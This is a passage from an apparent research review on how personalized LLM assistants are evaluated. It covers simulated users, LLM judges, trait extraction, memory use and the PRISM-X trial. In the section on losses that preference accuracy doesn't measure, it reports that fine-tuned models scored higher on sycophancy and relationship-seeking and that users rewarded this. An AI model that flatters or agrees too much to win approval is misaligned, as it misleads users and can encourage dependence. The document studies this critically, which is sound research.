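An even simpler predictor guesses whatever label that person uses most often. He and colleagues found that their method was 1.9 points worse than this predictor on harmlessness and 4.2 points better on helpfulness, but neither difference was statistically significant. Some people often choose "neutral", and a judge can gain accuracy by learning this habit without learning anything about their tastes.

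The hardest cases are those in which an annotator disagreed with the majority. The method got 36 to 37% of these right. He et al. point out that a predictor of the majority label would, by definition, get none of them right. But picking one of the three labels at random would get 33%. The models date from 2024 and early 2025, and newer ones may well make better use of the same explanations.

### GPT-4o in the place of 497 people

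Simulated users face a harder task, because they must also ask the questions and carry on the conversation. Kirk, Liu and colleagues (2026) tested this ability most directly in *PRISM-X*. They invited PRISM participants back to talk with four models and rank them, then repeated the experiment with GPT-4o playing 497 of these people. GPT-4o received each person's demographic details, their description of their values, and the instructions they had written for an ideal assistant.

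In one version, GPT-4o read the person's conversations with the four models and ranked the models. In the other, it held its own conversations with the models before ranking them. Kirk and colleagues compared both versions with people's consistency, measured by whether the ratings someone gave the four models agreed with the ranking they gave in the same session.

| | GPT-4o reads the person's conversations | GPT-4o holds its own conversations | The person's own ratings |
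|---|---|---|---|
| Correlation with people's overall scores for the four models | 0.99 | 0.98 | – |
| Names the person's favourite (chance is 25%) | 40.1% | 32.3% | 68.8% |
| Puts a pair of models in the person's order (chance is 50%) | 61% | 56% | 79% |

The simulation looks excellent for the group as a whole, but it was weak for individuals, and very weak for them in the version that resembles ordinary use. By the reported odds, people ranked the most popular of the four models first in about a third of trials. Always guessing that model, without knowing anything about the participants, would have done about as well as GPT-4o did after holding its own conversations.

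(The 68.8% compares two answers from the same session, so it isn't an accuracy ceiling in the earlier sense, but the gap is too large for that difference to explain.)

The 1,855 guesses can add up to the right ranking even though most of them are wrong. Suppose the four models are the favourites of 33%, 31%, 20% and 16% of people. A simulator that assigns each person a favourite at random, in these proportions, will reproduce the group result almost exactly but name the right favourite for only 27% of people (0.33² + 0.31² + 0.20² + 0.16²).

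Errors unrelated to the models also cancel out in the group result. GPT-4o strongly favored whichever model came first in its prompt. When it held its own conversations, it ranked the first model best in 44.9% of trials and the last model best in 7.2%. When it read people's conversations, the figures were 33.8% and 15.0%. People only slightly favored the last model, ranking it best in 28.6% of trials.

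Kirk and colleagues randomized the order, so each model benefited from the first position equally often. If half of a simulator's choices depend only on position and the other half follow the group's shares, the four models get about 29%, 28%, 22% and 20%. These shares are closer together than the true ones, but they are in the same order and correlate perfectly with them. For any one person, half the choices would still be noise. Without randomization, the position bias could also have reversed the group ranking.

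So a simulation like this might help a developer discard a clearly worse model, but it is a poor way to test whether each person got the right answer for them, which is what personalization requires. It may also fail to separate models that are close. The version that read people's conversations reversed the order of the top two models, which were the personalized model and the one that used the same training data without personalization.

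The simulated conversations also differed from the real ones. GPT-4o often raised familiar policy debates, such as universal basic income and remote work. Only real people raised some topics, including abortion, the Israel–Palestine conflict and events after GPT-4o's training data ended. Conversations by different simulated users resembled each other far more than those by different people, especially on emotional wellbeing. A personalized method tested on such users would face a narrower range of requests than real users make.

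Another model scored the users' messages from 1 to 10 on several qualities. Simulated users were more flattering and agreeable than people (3.4 compared with 1.2), repeated details from their profiles more often (3.6 compared with 1.4), and wrote much less naturally (2.3 compared with 7.3). Repeating profile details could make a personalized method look better than it is, because the simulated user keeps stating preferences that the system would have to infer from a real person.

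The differences also changed how conversations developed. When a real person became more flattering, the assistant tended to flatter more in its next reply, but it flattered less when a simulated user did the same. A test with simulated users could therefore miss a problem that grows during a real conversation.

### Newer simulators

Kirk and colleagues gave GPT-4o, a 2024 model, a fairly simple prompt. They note that other researchers have since trained models specifically to imitate users, none of which they tested. Their accuracy figures therefore describe a common method of the time, not the best that simulation can do.

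In *Do Simulated Users Push Back Like Real Users?*, Huang (2026) tested more recent models on a narrower question. Huang had each simulator write the user's next message in real conversations where the user had stated an opinion and the assistant had clearly challenged or endorsed it. An LLM then labelled whether the message pushed back against the assistant. Huang tested the Claude models on about 200 conversations each, and the others on about 1,800.

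| User | Pushed back after a challenge | Pushed back after an endorsement |
|---|---|---|
| Real people | 20.5% | 8.2% |
| GPT-6 Luna | 27.1% | 27.1% |
| GPT-6.1 Sol | 33.8% | 25.6% |
| Claude Sonnet 5.5 | 50.0% | 33.0% |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 43.4% | 23.6% |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 13.5% | 7.1% |

Real people objected more when the assistant disagreed with them. GPT-6 Luna, playing the user, objected equally often whether the assistant agreed or disagreed, and its objections depended much more on whether the assistant was right. When the assistant endorsed the user's opinion, Luna objected 16% of the time if another model judged that opinion correct and 58% of the time otherwise. In one case, a user argued that nothing ever falls into a black hole, and the assistant agreed that an outside observer never sees it happen. The real user repeated the argument, while Luna explained why the argument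 was wrong.

A simulator like this would be a bad stand-in for Ana, because it could abandon any view of hers that it judged mistaken. Instructing Luna to use only what the user had shown and to react to whether the assistant agreed brought the difference between challenges and endorsements close to that of real people. But the instruction almost specifies the desired result, so it may not improve behaviour in other respects.

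Luna also restated its request after 21% of challenges ("I meant ..."), and about half of the restatements Huang had checked were a way of insisting. Counting those as pushback narrows the gap with real people by a third or more. The two larger Claude models reacted to disagreement about as strongly as people did but pushed back far too often overall. A simulator can therefore match people's sensitivity to disagreement without matching their overall rate of pushback, and Huang recommends measuring sensitivity separately for each simulator.

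*UserArena* (2026) compared two ways of ranking products with simulated shoppers, then checked the results against an experiment with real customers. GPT-6-Sol and GPT-6-Luna both picked the better ranking but overstated the difference in clicks, by factors of 1.6 and 2.2. The best simulator reproduced 71% of the real difference, and a small general-purpose model reproduced almost none of it. The study tested only one pair of rankings, so we can't tell whether the GPT-6 models always exaggerate.

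A simulated user's preferences also depend partly on which model plays the user. *Online LLM Personalization from Pairwise Preferences Across Users* (2026) had two models judge the same answers on behalf of the same 1,050 simulated students. The two models' choices matched 64 to 68% of the time. Some of the mismatch is random, because the benchmark samples each choice from the judge's probabilities. Still, a method that perfectly learned a student's preferences as simulated by one judge would get many of the other judge's choices wrong. A personalized method should at least keep its advantage when a different model plays the users.

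### Extracting traits from real chats

Judges, simulators and assistants often rely on a profile that another model wrote from a person's earlier chats, so mistakes in the profile carry over into their outputs. *Re-Centering Humans in LLM Personalization* (Zhang, Liu and August, 2026) examines how accurate these profiles are and whether models use them when appropriate.

In one study, Llama-3.3-70B listed lasting traits of 77 users, such as "user prefers bullet points". The chats of 47 users came from WildChat, a public collection of real conversations, and the other 30 users were synthetic, from three personalization benchmarks. Three annotators marked each of the 1,983 traits as accepted, rejected or uncertain. The share they rejected or marked as uncertain was 22 percentage points higher for real chats than for synthetic ones.

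The most common mistake was generalizing too far, such as when a model concluded from one translation request that the user was learning French. GPT-5.4 sorted the uncertain cases and put 54% in this category. In another 20%, the visible conversation didn't support the trait, and in 16%, a model had confused the task with the person. For example, it credited a user with five years of marketing experience that belonged to a fictional applicant in a cover letter.

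Synthetic chats make these mistakes less likely, because benchmark designers usually choose the traits first and then have a model write conversations that reveal them. Real people also ask for things on behalf of friends, employers and invented characters. In the real data, Zhang and colleagues identified users by a scrambled internet address, which several people may share. The annotators agreed only modestly, with a kappa of 0.31 (0 is chance and 1 is perfect agreement), and they could check only whether the chats supported a trait, not whether the user actually had it.

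Many of the errors were fixable. Zhang and colleagues trained a small classifier on the annotators' decisions, and it caught 93% of the problematic traits, although about 40% of the traits it flagged were fine. In a test with 250 traits, sending flagged traits back to the extraction model for revision raised the acceptance rate from 58% to over 90%.

Even an accurate trait is often irrelevant. In the second stage, annotators and five language models labeled 3,969 combinations of a trait and a new prompt by whether the trait should affect the answer. Each annotator marked about 20% as relevant, while the models marked 40 to 60%.

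The models agreed with each other more than the annotators did, with an average kappa of 0.60 compared with 0.43. Agreement between models and annotators was only 0.30. A researcher who checked one LLM judge against another would have been reassured by their agreement, even though both used far too many traits.

| Model | Share of its chosen traits that annotators also chose | Share of the annotators' traits that it found |
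|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.3-70B | 27% | 98% |
| GPT-5.4 | 33% | 82% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 37% | 84% |
| Qwen3-4B, before training | 27% | 94% |
| Qwen3-4B, after training on annotators' decisions | 61% | 67% |

Labeling every trait irrelevant would have matched the annotators' majority about 80% of the time, while the best untrained model reached 72%. Such a rule would be useless for personalization, but the comparison shows how much accuracy the models lost by selecting extra traits. The problem is probably worse in ordinary use, because Zhang and colleagues had removed combinations of user and prompt for which Llama predicted fewer than two relevant traits.

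Training helped the small Qwen model leave out irrelevant traits. Before training, it selected "the user is creative" for a simple factual question because the explanation could be connected to creative processes. After training, it left the trait out because it shouldn't change a basic definition. But the trained model missed a third of the traits the annotators wanted, and the annotators were again judging for somebody else. Ana might want her faith to affect more of her answers than a stranger would guess, or fewer.

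## Trials with real users and the side effects of personalization

Only Ana can say which answer she prefers. Most studies of personalized models don't collect judgments from the people the models are meant for. Two recent trials did, while a third used people who judged on behalf of strangers.

### PRISM-X: the same people two years later

In September 2025, 530 PRISM participants from 52 countries returned for the human half of Kirk and colleagues' trial. Without knowing which was which, they compared four models, two of them trained on the preferences that PRISM had collected about two years earlier:

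- **Base model.** Llama 3.1 8B Instruct, an open model with 8 billion parameters.
- **Pooled fine-tuning.** The base model after direct preference optimization on all the PRISM preferences together.
- **Personalized fine-tuning.** The base model trained on the same preferences with P-RLHF, which adds a learned embedding for each user.
- **Prompting.** A Llama model with 8 or 70 billion parameters that received information about the participant in its prompt. This was either demographic details alone or those details plus a profile that GPT-4o had written from the person's PRISM data.

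Participants had four rounds of conversation, one each about anything they liked, their values, a controversial topic and their emotional wellbeing. In each round they wrote an opening prompt and picked the best of the four models' answers. They then talked to all four side by side for at least two minutes, ranked them, and rated each conversation from 0 to 100.

| Model | Share of first choices | Rating compared with base | Same, adjusted for length |
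|---|---|---|---|
| Personalized fine-tuning | 31.8% | +5.8 | +3.3 |
| Pooled fine-tuning | 28.5% | +4.3 | +2.5 |
| Base model | 22.0% | – | – |
| Prompting | 17.7% | −3.6 | −2.0 |

People clearly preferred the fine-tuned models, but pooled training provided most of the benefit. Of the first choices that went to one of the two fine-tuned models, 53% were for the personalized one, a difference of borderline statistical significance (p = 0.054 after correction for multiple comparisons). After the full conversations, people rated the personalized model 1.46 points higher than the pooled one, but they didn't rank it first significantly more often. They said they would pay about 10 cents more for a weekly subscription to it than to the pooled model.

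The 1.46-point gap also depends on how the analysis handles technical faults. About 7% of conversations contained an error message in place of an answer, and the pooled model had the most server errors. The main analysis adjusts for these errors statistically, while an appendix gives the results with them removed. The gap shrinks to about 0.7 points without the rounds that contained an error and to about 0.4 without the participants who saw one. Neither is large enough to rule out chance. The small lead in first choices hardly changes, so it is the better evidence that personal training helped.

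Even that lead may not come from the personal embeddings. No participant talked to a model using someone else's embedding, so the swap test described earlier was not run. The two training methods also differ in their penalties, so the personalized model may lead because its shared part is slightly better.

Kirk and colleagues also asked participants which opening answer felt most personalized. Compared with the base model, the odds of being picked were 1.5 times as high for the pooled model and 1.6 times as high for the personalized one, and the difference between those two could be due to chance. The odds for the prompting model, which had been given participants' details, were only 0.8 times those for the base model, which had no information about them. In 79% of rounds, people named the same answer as their favourite and as the most personalized, so they may have been judging general appeal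 on both questions. Asking users whether an assistant feels personalized would therefore be a poor test of actual personalization.

### How much of the preference was for longer answers

The fine-tuned models' opening answers averaged 355 characters, compared with 306 for the base model and 262 for the prompting model. With every 100 characters of extra length, an answer's odds of being picked were higher by a factor of 1.57. At that rate, the 49 characters that the fine-tuned models added over the base model would multiply their odds by about 1.25 (1.57 to the power 0.49).

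Before any adjustment, the odds of choosing the personalized model were 1.46 times those of choosing the base model, and the odds of choosing the pooled model were 1.31 times as high. Dividing both ratios by 1.25 gives about 1.17 and 1.05, close to the 1.14 and 1.02 in the published analysis, which adjusts for each answer's length. Length could therefore explain nearly all of the pooled model's lead over the base model in first choices, and about two-thirds of the personalized model's lead. It explains little of the gap between the two fine-tuned models, whose opening answers were about equally long.

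Results for the full conversations are harder to adjust for length. After adjusting for total length, both fine-tuned models had 1.19 times the base model's odds of being ranked first, so the personalized model no longer led the other fine-tuned model. But people may talk longer to a model they like, so this adjustment could remove part of a real preference.

After adjustment for answer length, the prompting model's disadvantage in first choices and rankings disappeared, though its ratings stayed about 2 points below the base model's. Its poor showing was therefore mostly due to its short answers. The result is also weak evidence about leading commercial assistants, because Kirk and colleagues used small open models and did not optimize the prompts. Participants chose the 70-billion-parameter version less often than the 8-billion one, so more parameters didn't help in this case.

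### Why the pooled model came so close

Kirk and colleagues suggest that pooled training may already adapt a model to people through the topics they raise. If people who ask about grief mostly like warm answers, a pooled model can learn to answer those questions warmly without knowing who is asking. If Ana often asks about grief, the model will already suit her fairly well.

The conversations about emotional wellbeing offer a rough test of whether the pooled model relies on familiar topics, because the original PRISM study had no such category. If it does, its advantage over the base model should shrink more there than the personalized model's. In first choices, the pooled model's odds compared with the base model fell from 1.35 on the familiar kinds of conversation to about 1.19 on emotional wellbeing, while the personalized model's stayed near 1.45. This is consistent with the pooled model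 relying on familiar topics, but the estimates are uncertain enough that the drop could easily be chance.

There are simpler explanations too. Most people may want much the same things from a chatbot, or PRISM may have too few choices per person for a model to learn the rest. Changing tastes seem a less likely cause. When participants saw the instructions for an ideal assistant that they had written in 2023, 92% agreed that these still represented their preferences. (Given the chance, 47% edited them anyway, mostly lightly.)

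### Answers that use a person's memories

Commercial assistants usually personalize by storing facts about the user and adding them to the prompt. *Memory-Aware Reward Modeling*, from October 2026, tested this approach with 87 people, using their own questions and memories. Each participant ran a prompt in their ChatGPT account that extracted a profile and a list of recent questions, then added events from the past month. For each question, the researchers' system retrieved nine memories. One of three models then answered it once with the memories and once without.

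| Condition | Preferred memory | Preferred no memory | About the same |
|---|---|---|---|
| Conservative prompt | 43.3% | 40.6% | 16.1% |
| Ordinary prompt | 38.7% | 41.9% | 19.4% |
| Aggressive prompt | 34.6% | 49.3% | 16.2% |
| GPT-5.2, ordinary prompt | 44.1% | 34.9% | 21.1% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro, ordinary prompt | 30.7% | 59.5% | 9.8% |
| Claude Opus 5, ordinary prompt | 48.1% | 36.5% | 15.4% |

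The ordinary prompt told the model to use memories where they were relevant and appropriate. The conservative prompt allowed them only if they would meaningfully improve the answer, and the aggressive prompt encouraged using them whenever possible. If the 821 judgments were split evenly among the three prompts, the margin of error on the difference between the first two columns would be about 11 points. On that assumption, only the aggressive prompt had a clear effect, which was to make answers worse.

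The choice of model seems to matter more than the prompt. Memories helped GPT-5.2 and Claude Opus 5 somewhat and hurt Gemini 3.1 Pro a lot. (No mix of the three models' rows can produce the overall figures for the ordinary prompt, so some of these percentages must cover different sets of comparisons.)

One participant asked whether to watch "them" in one sitting or over a few evenings. The answer with memories could suggest one film a night because the memories mentioned a Spider-Man trilogy, while the answer without memories had to ask what "them" meant. The participant slightly preferred the first. Another participant asked when to work on a presentation due the next day. The answer with memories put the main block of work at noon, when the participant was most productive according to the profile. The participant thought the answer without memories, which was longer and more detailed, was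 much better, but gave no reason.

Across the study, the strongest predictors that people would prefer the memory answer were that it had more headings and was longer than the alternative. The relevance of the memories came third.

Some automatic evaluators favored answers that used memory much more often than people did. On 291 pairs where people had a clear preference, they chose the memory answer 45% of the time, while GPT-5.2, acting as the judge, chose it 67% of the time. Skywork-Reward-V2, a reward model, chose it 81% of the time when the memories were in its input, but only 20% of the time for the same answers when they weren't. None of these evaluators matched people's choices more than 59% of the time, and always picking the answer without memory would have matched 55%. A developer who relied on GPT-5.2, or on Skywork with the memories in its input, would have concluded that memory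 improved the answers.

The comparisons used only the 15 in 100 answers that memory changed most, so they are limited evidence about everyday use. Under ordinary prompting, people preferred the version without memory by 3 points. If memory made a real difference to only 15 answers in 100, the net loss would be about half a preferred answer per 100 questions, which few users would notice.

Other design choices could have put memory at a disadvantage. The extraction prompt skipped questions that depended on earlier conversations, the ones where memory might help most. The system supplied nine memories whether or not any were useful, so it accompanied the question about the presentation with the fact that the person had played FIFA after work. Participants also knew that the two answers used memory differently, though not which was which, and this may have made them look for personal references.

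### When the relevant facts are already known

A model might use memories badly because it picks the wrong ones. In the third stage of their study on extracting traits from real chats, described in the previous section, Zhang and colleagues avoided this problem by giving five models only the traits that most human annotators had marked as relevant to the prompt. Three annotators then compared each personalized answer with a generic one from the same model on a scale from 1 to 5, where 3 meant no preference.

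The annotators judged 54.6% of the personalized answers to be equal to or worse than the generic ones. The average rating was 3.18, slightly in favour of personalization. On average, the annotators slightly preferred the personalized answers from GPT-5.4 and Claude Sonnet 4.6, but they preferred the generic answers from Qwen3.5 and Gemma 4. The ranking of the models is uncertain because the annotators judged only 80 pairs of answers, or about 16 per model if the split was even.

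LLM judges again scored personalization higher than people did, with averages from 3.41 to 4.02. Several open models gave higher scores to answers that mentioned a trait outright, with phrases such as "Given your interest in machine learning". The annotators rated such answers only 0.03 points higher than others, and Claude Sonnet 4.6 rated them 0.39 points lower. Across the five models, those that mentioned traits more often in their own answers also tended to favor such answers more as judges.

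This test is weaker evidence of what users want than the memory study. The annotators were judging for strangers, and the prompts came from a separate dataset, not from the users whose traits the models received. The annotators also said which answer they preferred in light of each trait separately. That drew their attention to the personal content and may have favoured the personalized answers. Overlooked personalization therefore probably doesn't explain why the benefit they found was small, although a real user might notice a good fit that a stranger would miss.

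### Over-personalization

Over-personalization means using personal information where it adds nothing or makes the answer worse. Feng, Gan and colleagues (2026), in *How Does Personalized Memory Shape LLM Behavior?*, give the example of a user who asks for audio to help them sleep. The assistant remembers that the user likes music with a strong rhythm and recommends fast tracks.

Feng and colleagues tested how well models avoid this mistake by giving them a request and a stored preference. The models had to choose whether to ignore the preference, use it alongside general advice, or build the answer around it. When the right choice was to ignore it, people were correct 86% of the time, compared with 38% for DeepSeek-V3, 28% for GPT-4.1, 12% for GPT-5 and 6% for the small model Qwen2.5-7B. The models scored this low even though their instructions told them to consider whether each preference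 applied. With three to eight irrelevant preferences, people rejected all of them in 75% of cases, and GPT-5 did so in none.

The paper calls this inverse scaling, meaning that more capable models do worse. The evidence is weak, because the smallest of the four models had the lowest score in the test with one preference. GPT-5 is also no longer a current model, though the BenchPreS results described earlier suggest that newer models had similar problems. GPT-4.1 wrote the requests and helped write the preferences, so the benchmark can show that models fail to ignore irrelevant facts, but not how often this situation arises in real conversations.

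Feng and colleagues also checked their list of error types against 100 bad answers from a commercial personalized assistant. One common error in their benchmark was limiting suggestions to what the user already liked when broader ones would have helped too. Another was adding personal suggestions to an answer that needed only general ones. Their proposed method infers what the user probably meant from the phrasing of the request before it selects which memories to use. It fixed nearly 80% of the bad cases from a large commercial assistant.

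This is evidence that over-personalization happens in deployed products, but it can't show how common the problem is, because the researchers started from known failures. It also can't show whether the fix would worsen answers that memory had improved. A company could measure both by switching memory off for a random share of requests and asking users to compare the answers.

### Losses that preference accuracy doesn't measure

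Training a reward model to predict a user's preferences can make it worse at judging reasoning and safety. Dong and colleagues started with an existing reward model and trained a separate copy on each user's preferences. They then tested the copies on RewardBench, which measures how well reward models distinguish better answers from worse ones in chat, reasoning and safety. On the two synthetic datasets, PersonalLLM and P-SOUPS, the copies predicted preferences much more accurately, but their performance on reasoning and safety fell by up to 20%. The researchers call this loss the personalization tax. On Reddit TL;DR, neither kind of score changed much.

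It isn't clear that personalization caused the loss. Training a model further on any narrow dataset can weaken abilities that the dataset doesn't exercise. P-SOUPS, for example, rewards qualities such as brevity or unfriendliness, and a brief answer can still be unsafe. Dong and colleagues do not report what happened to a copy trained on all users' preferences together. If that copy lost as much, the cause would be the new training data, not personalization. The best comparison would use the same number of pairs from the same dataset, drawn from many users instead of one.

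The results on TL;DR show that fitting a model to one person doesn't always have this side effect. But those models learned little about their users, so the results don't show that a model can learn a person's taste without it. RewardBench tests the reward model itself, and an assistant trained with that model could be more or less safe than a lower score suggests.

Flattery and friendliness differ from other drawbacks of personalization because users tend to reward them. Kirk and colleagues used GPT-5.4 to score the conversations in their trial from 1 to 10. The fine-tuned models scored 0.50 points higher than the other two on sycophancy (flattery and too much agreement) and 0.63 points higher on relationship-seeking, which includes acting like a friend and claiming shared experiences. They also scored 0.46 points higher on how specific their answers were.

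All three traits were associated with higher ratings from participants, even after adjusting for length. Each extra point of sycophancy was associated with 2.25 more rating points, and each extra point of specificity with 4.88. Multiplying these by the increases in each trait gives about 1.1 rating points for sycophancy and 2.2 for specificity. These correlations don't prove that sycophancy raised the ratings, but they suggest that some of fine-tuning's success came from a trait that may not be good for users.

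Personalization itself seems to have added little to this problem. The personalized model scored highest for sycophancy and relationship-seeking, but the published estimates imply that the pooled model was only about a tenth of a point behind on each. Nearly all of the increase therefore came from training on people's preferences, whether pooled or personalized. Stronger personalization might increase sycophancy more. If Ana consistently rewards agreement, a model that learns her preferences well should learn to agree with her, whereas a pooled model would average her choices with those of people who like to be challenged.

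The way an assistant learns about people also affects whether they accept it. The participants rated six sources of information for usefulness, comfort and how much control they left the user. Two of them, stated preferences and ratings of answers, averaged 74 out of 100. The other four, which don't require users to say anything about their preferences, averaged about 52. These included facial expressions and chat history. Chat history, which memory features often rely on, scored around 64. The participants had already volunteered twice to rate chatbot answers, so they may be unusually comfortable doing so.

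### Designing a trial that could find a personal benefit

A trial should let people judge answers to their own questions without knowing which system wrote them. It should mainly compare a personalized model with a pooled one trained on the same data. A third version, using another participant's personal parameters, would add a swap test. If the trial tests memory, some of the questions should be a random sample of what people ask, so that the trial can measure how often memory changes an answer and whether the change helps.

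The gap in first choices between the two fine-tuned models gives an idea of the size required. If people really choose the personalized model 52.7% of the time, an 80% chance of detecting the difference takes

n = (1.96 + 0.84)² × 0.25 / 0.027² ≈ 2,700 comparisons

Kirk and colleagues had about 1,200 rounds in which people picked one of these two models as their favourite. Showing only two answers at a time would make every round usable, so 530 people could provide enough data with five or six rounds each. In practice, somewhat more data should be needed, because one person's choices tend to be related.

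Repeating some comparisons a few days later would show how noisy the choices are. The small retest in the memory study would imply, under the simplest noise model, that each choice has a 20% chance of being flipped. At that rate, a true share of 54.5% would appear as 52.7%, so a result that looks negligible could reflect a preference about 1.7 times as far from an even split.

Controlling answer length during generation is better than adjusting for it afterwards. Researchers can generate several answers from each model and pair those with similar length and formatting. But some users may prefer short answers, and matching would hide any benefit from learning that. Researchers could solve this problem by also testing a model trained on all users' data, with a length setting for each user. If it does as well as the fully personalized model, the product needs only the length setting.

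Researchers should also test the same models for safety, reasoning and sycophancy, again comparing them with the pooled model. They should contact participants again after several weeks of use. The average session in the PRISM-X trial took 52 minutes, which is too short to learn whether a flattering assistant gave bad advice or encouraged someone to depend on it. Participants could say whether they had acted on the advice, how it turned out, and which answer they would choose now.
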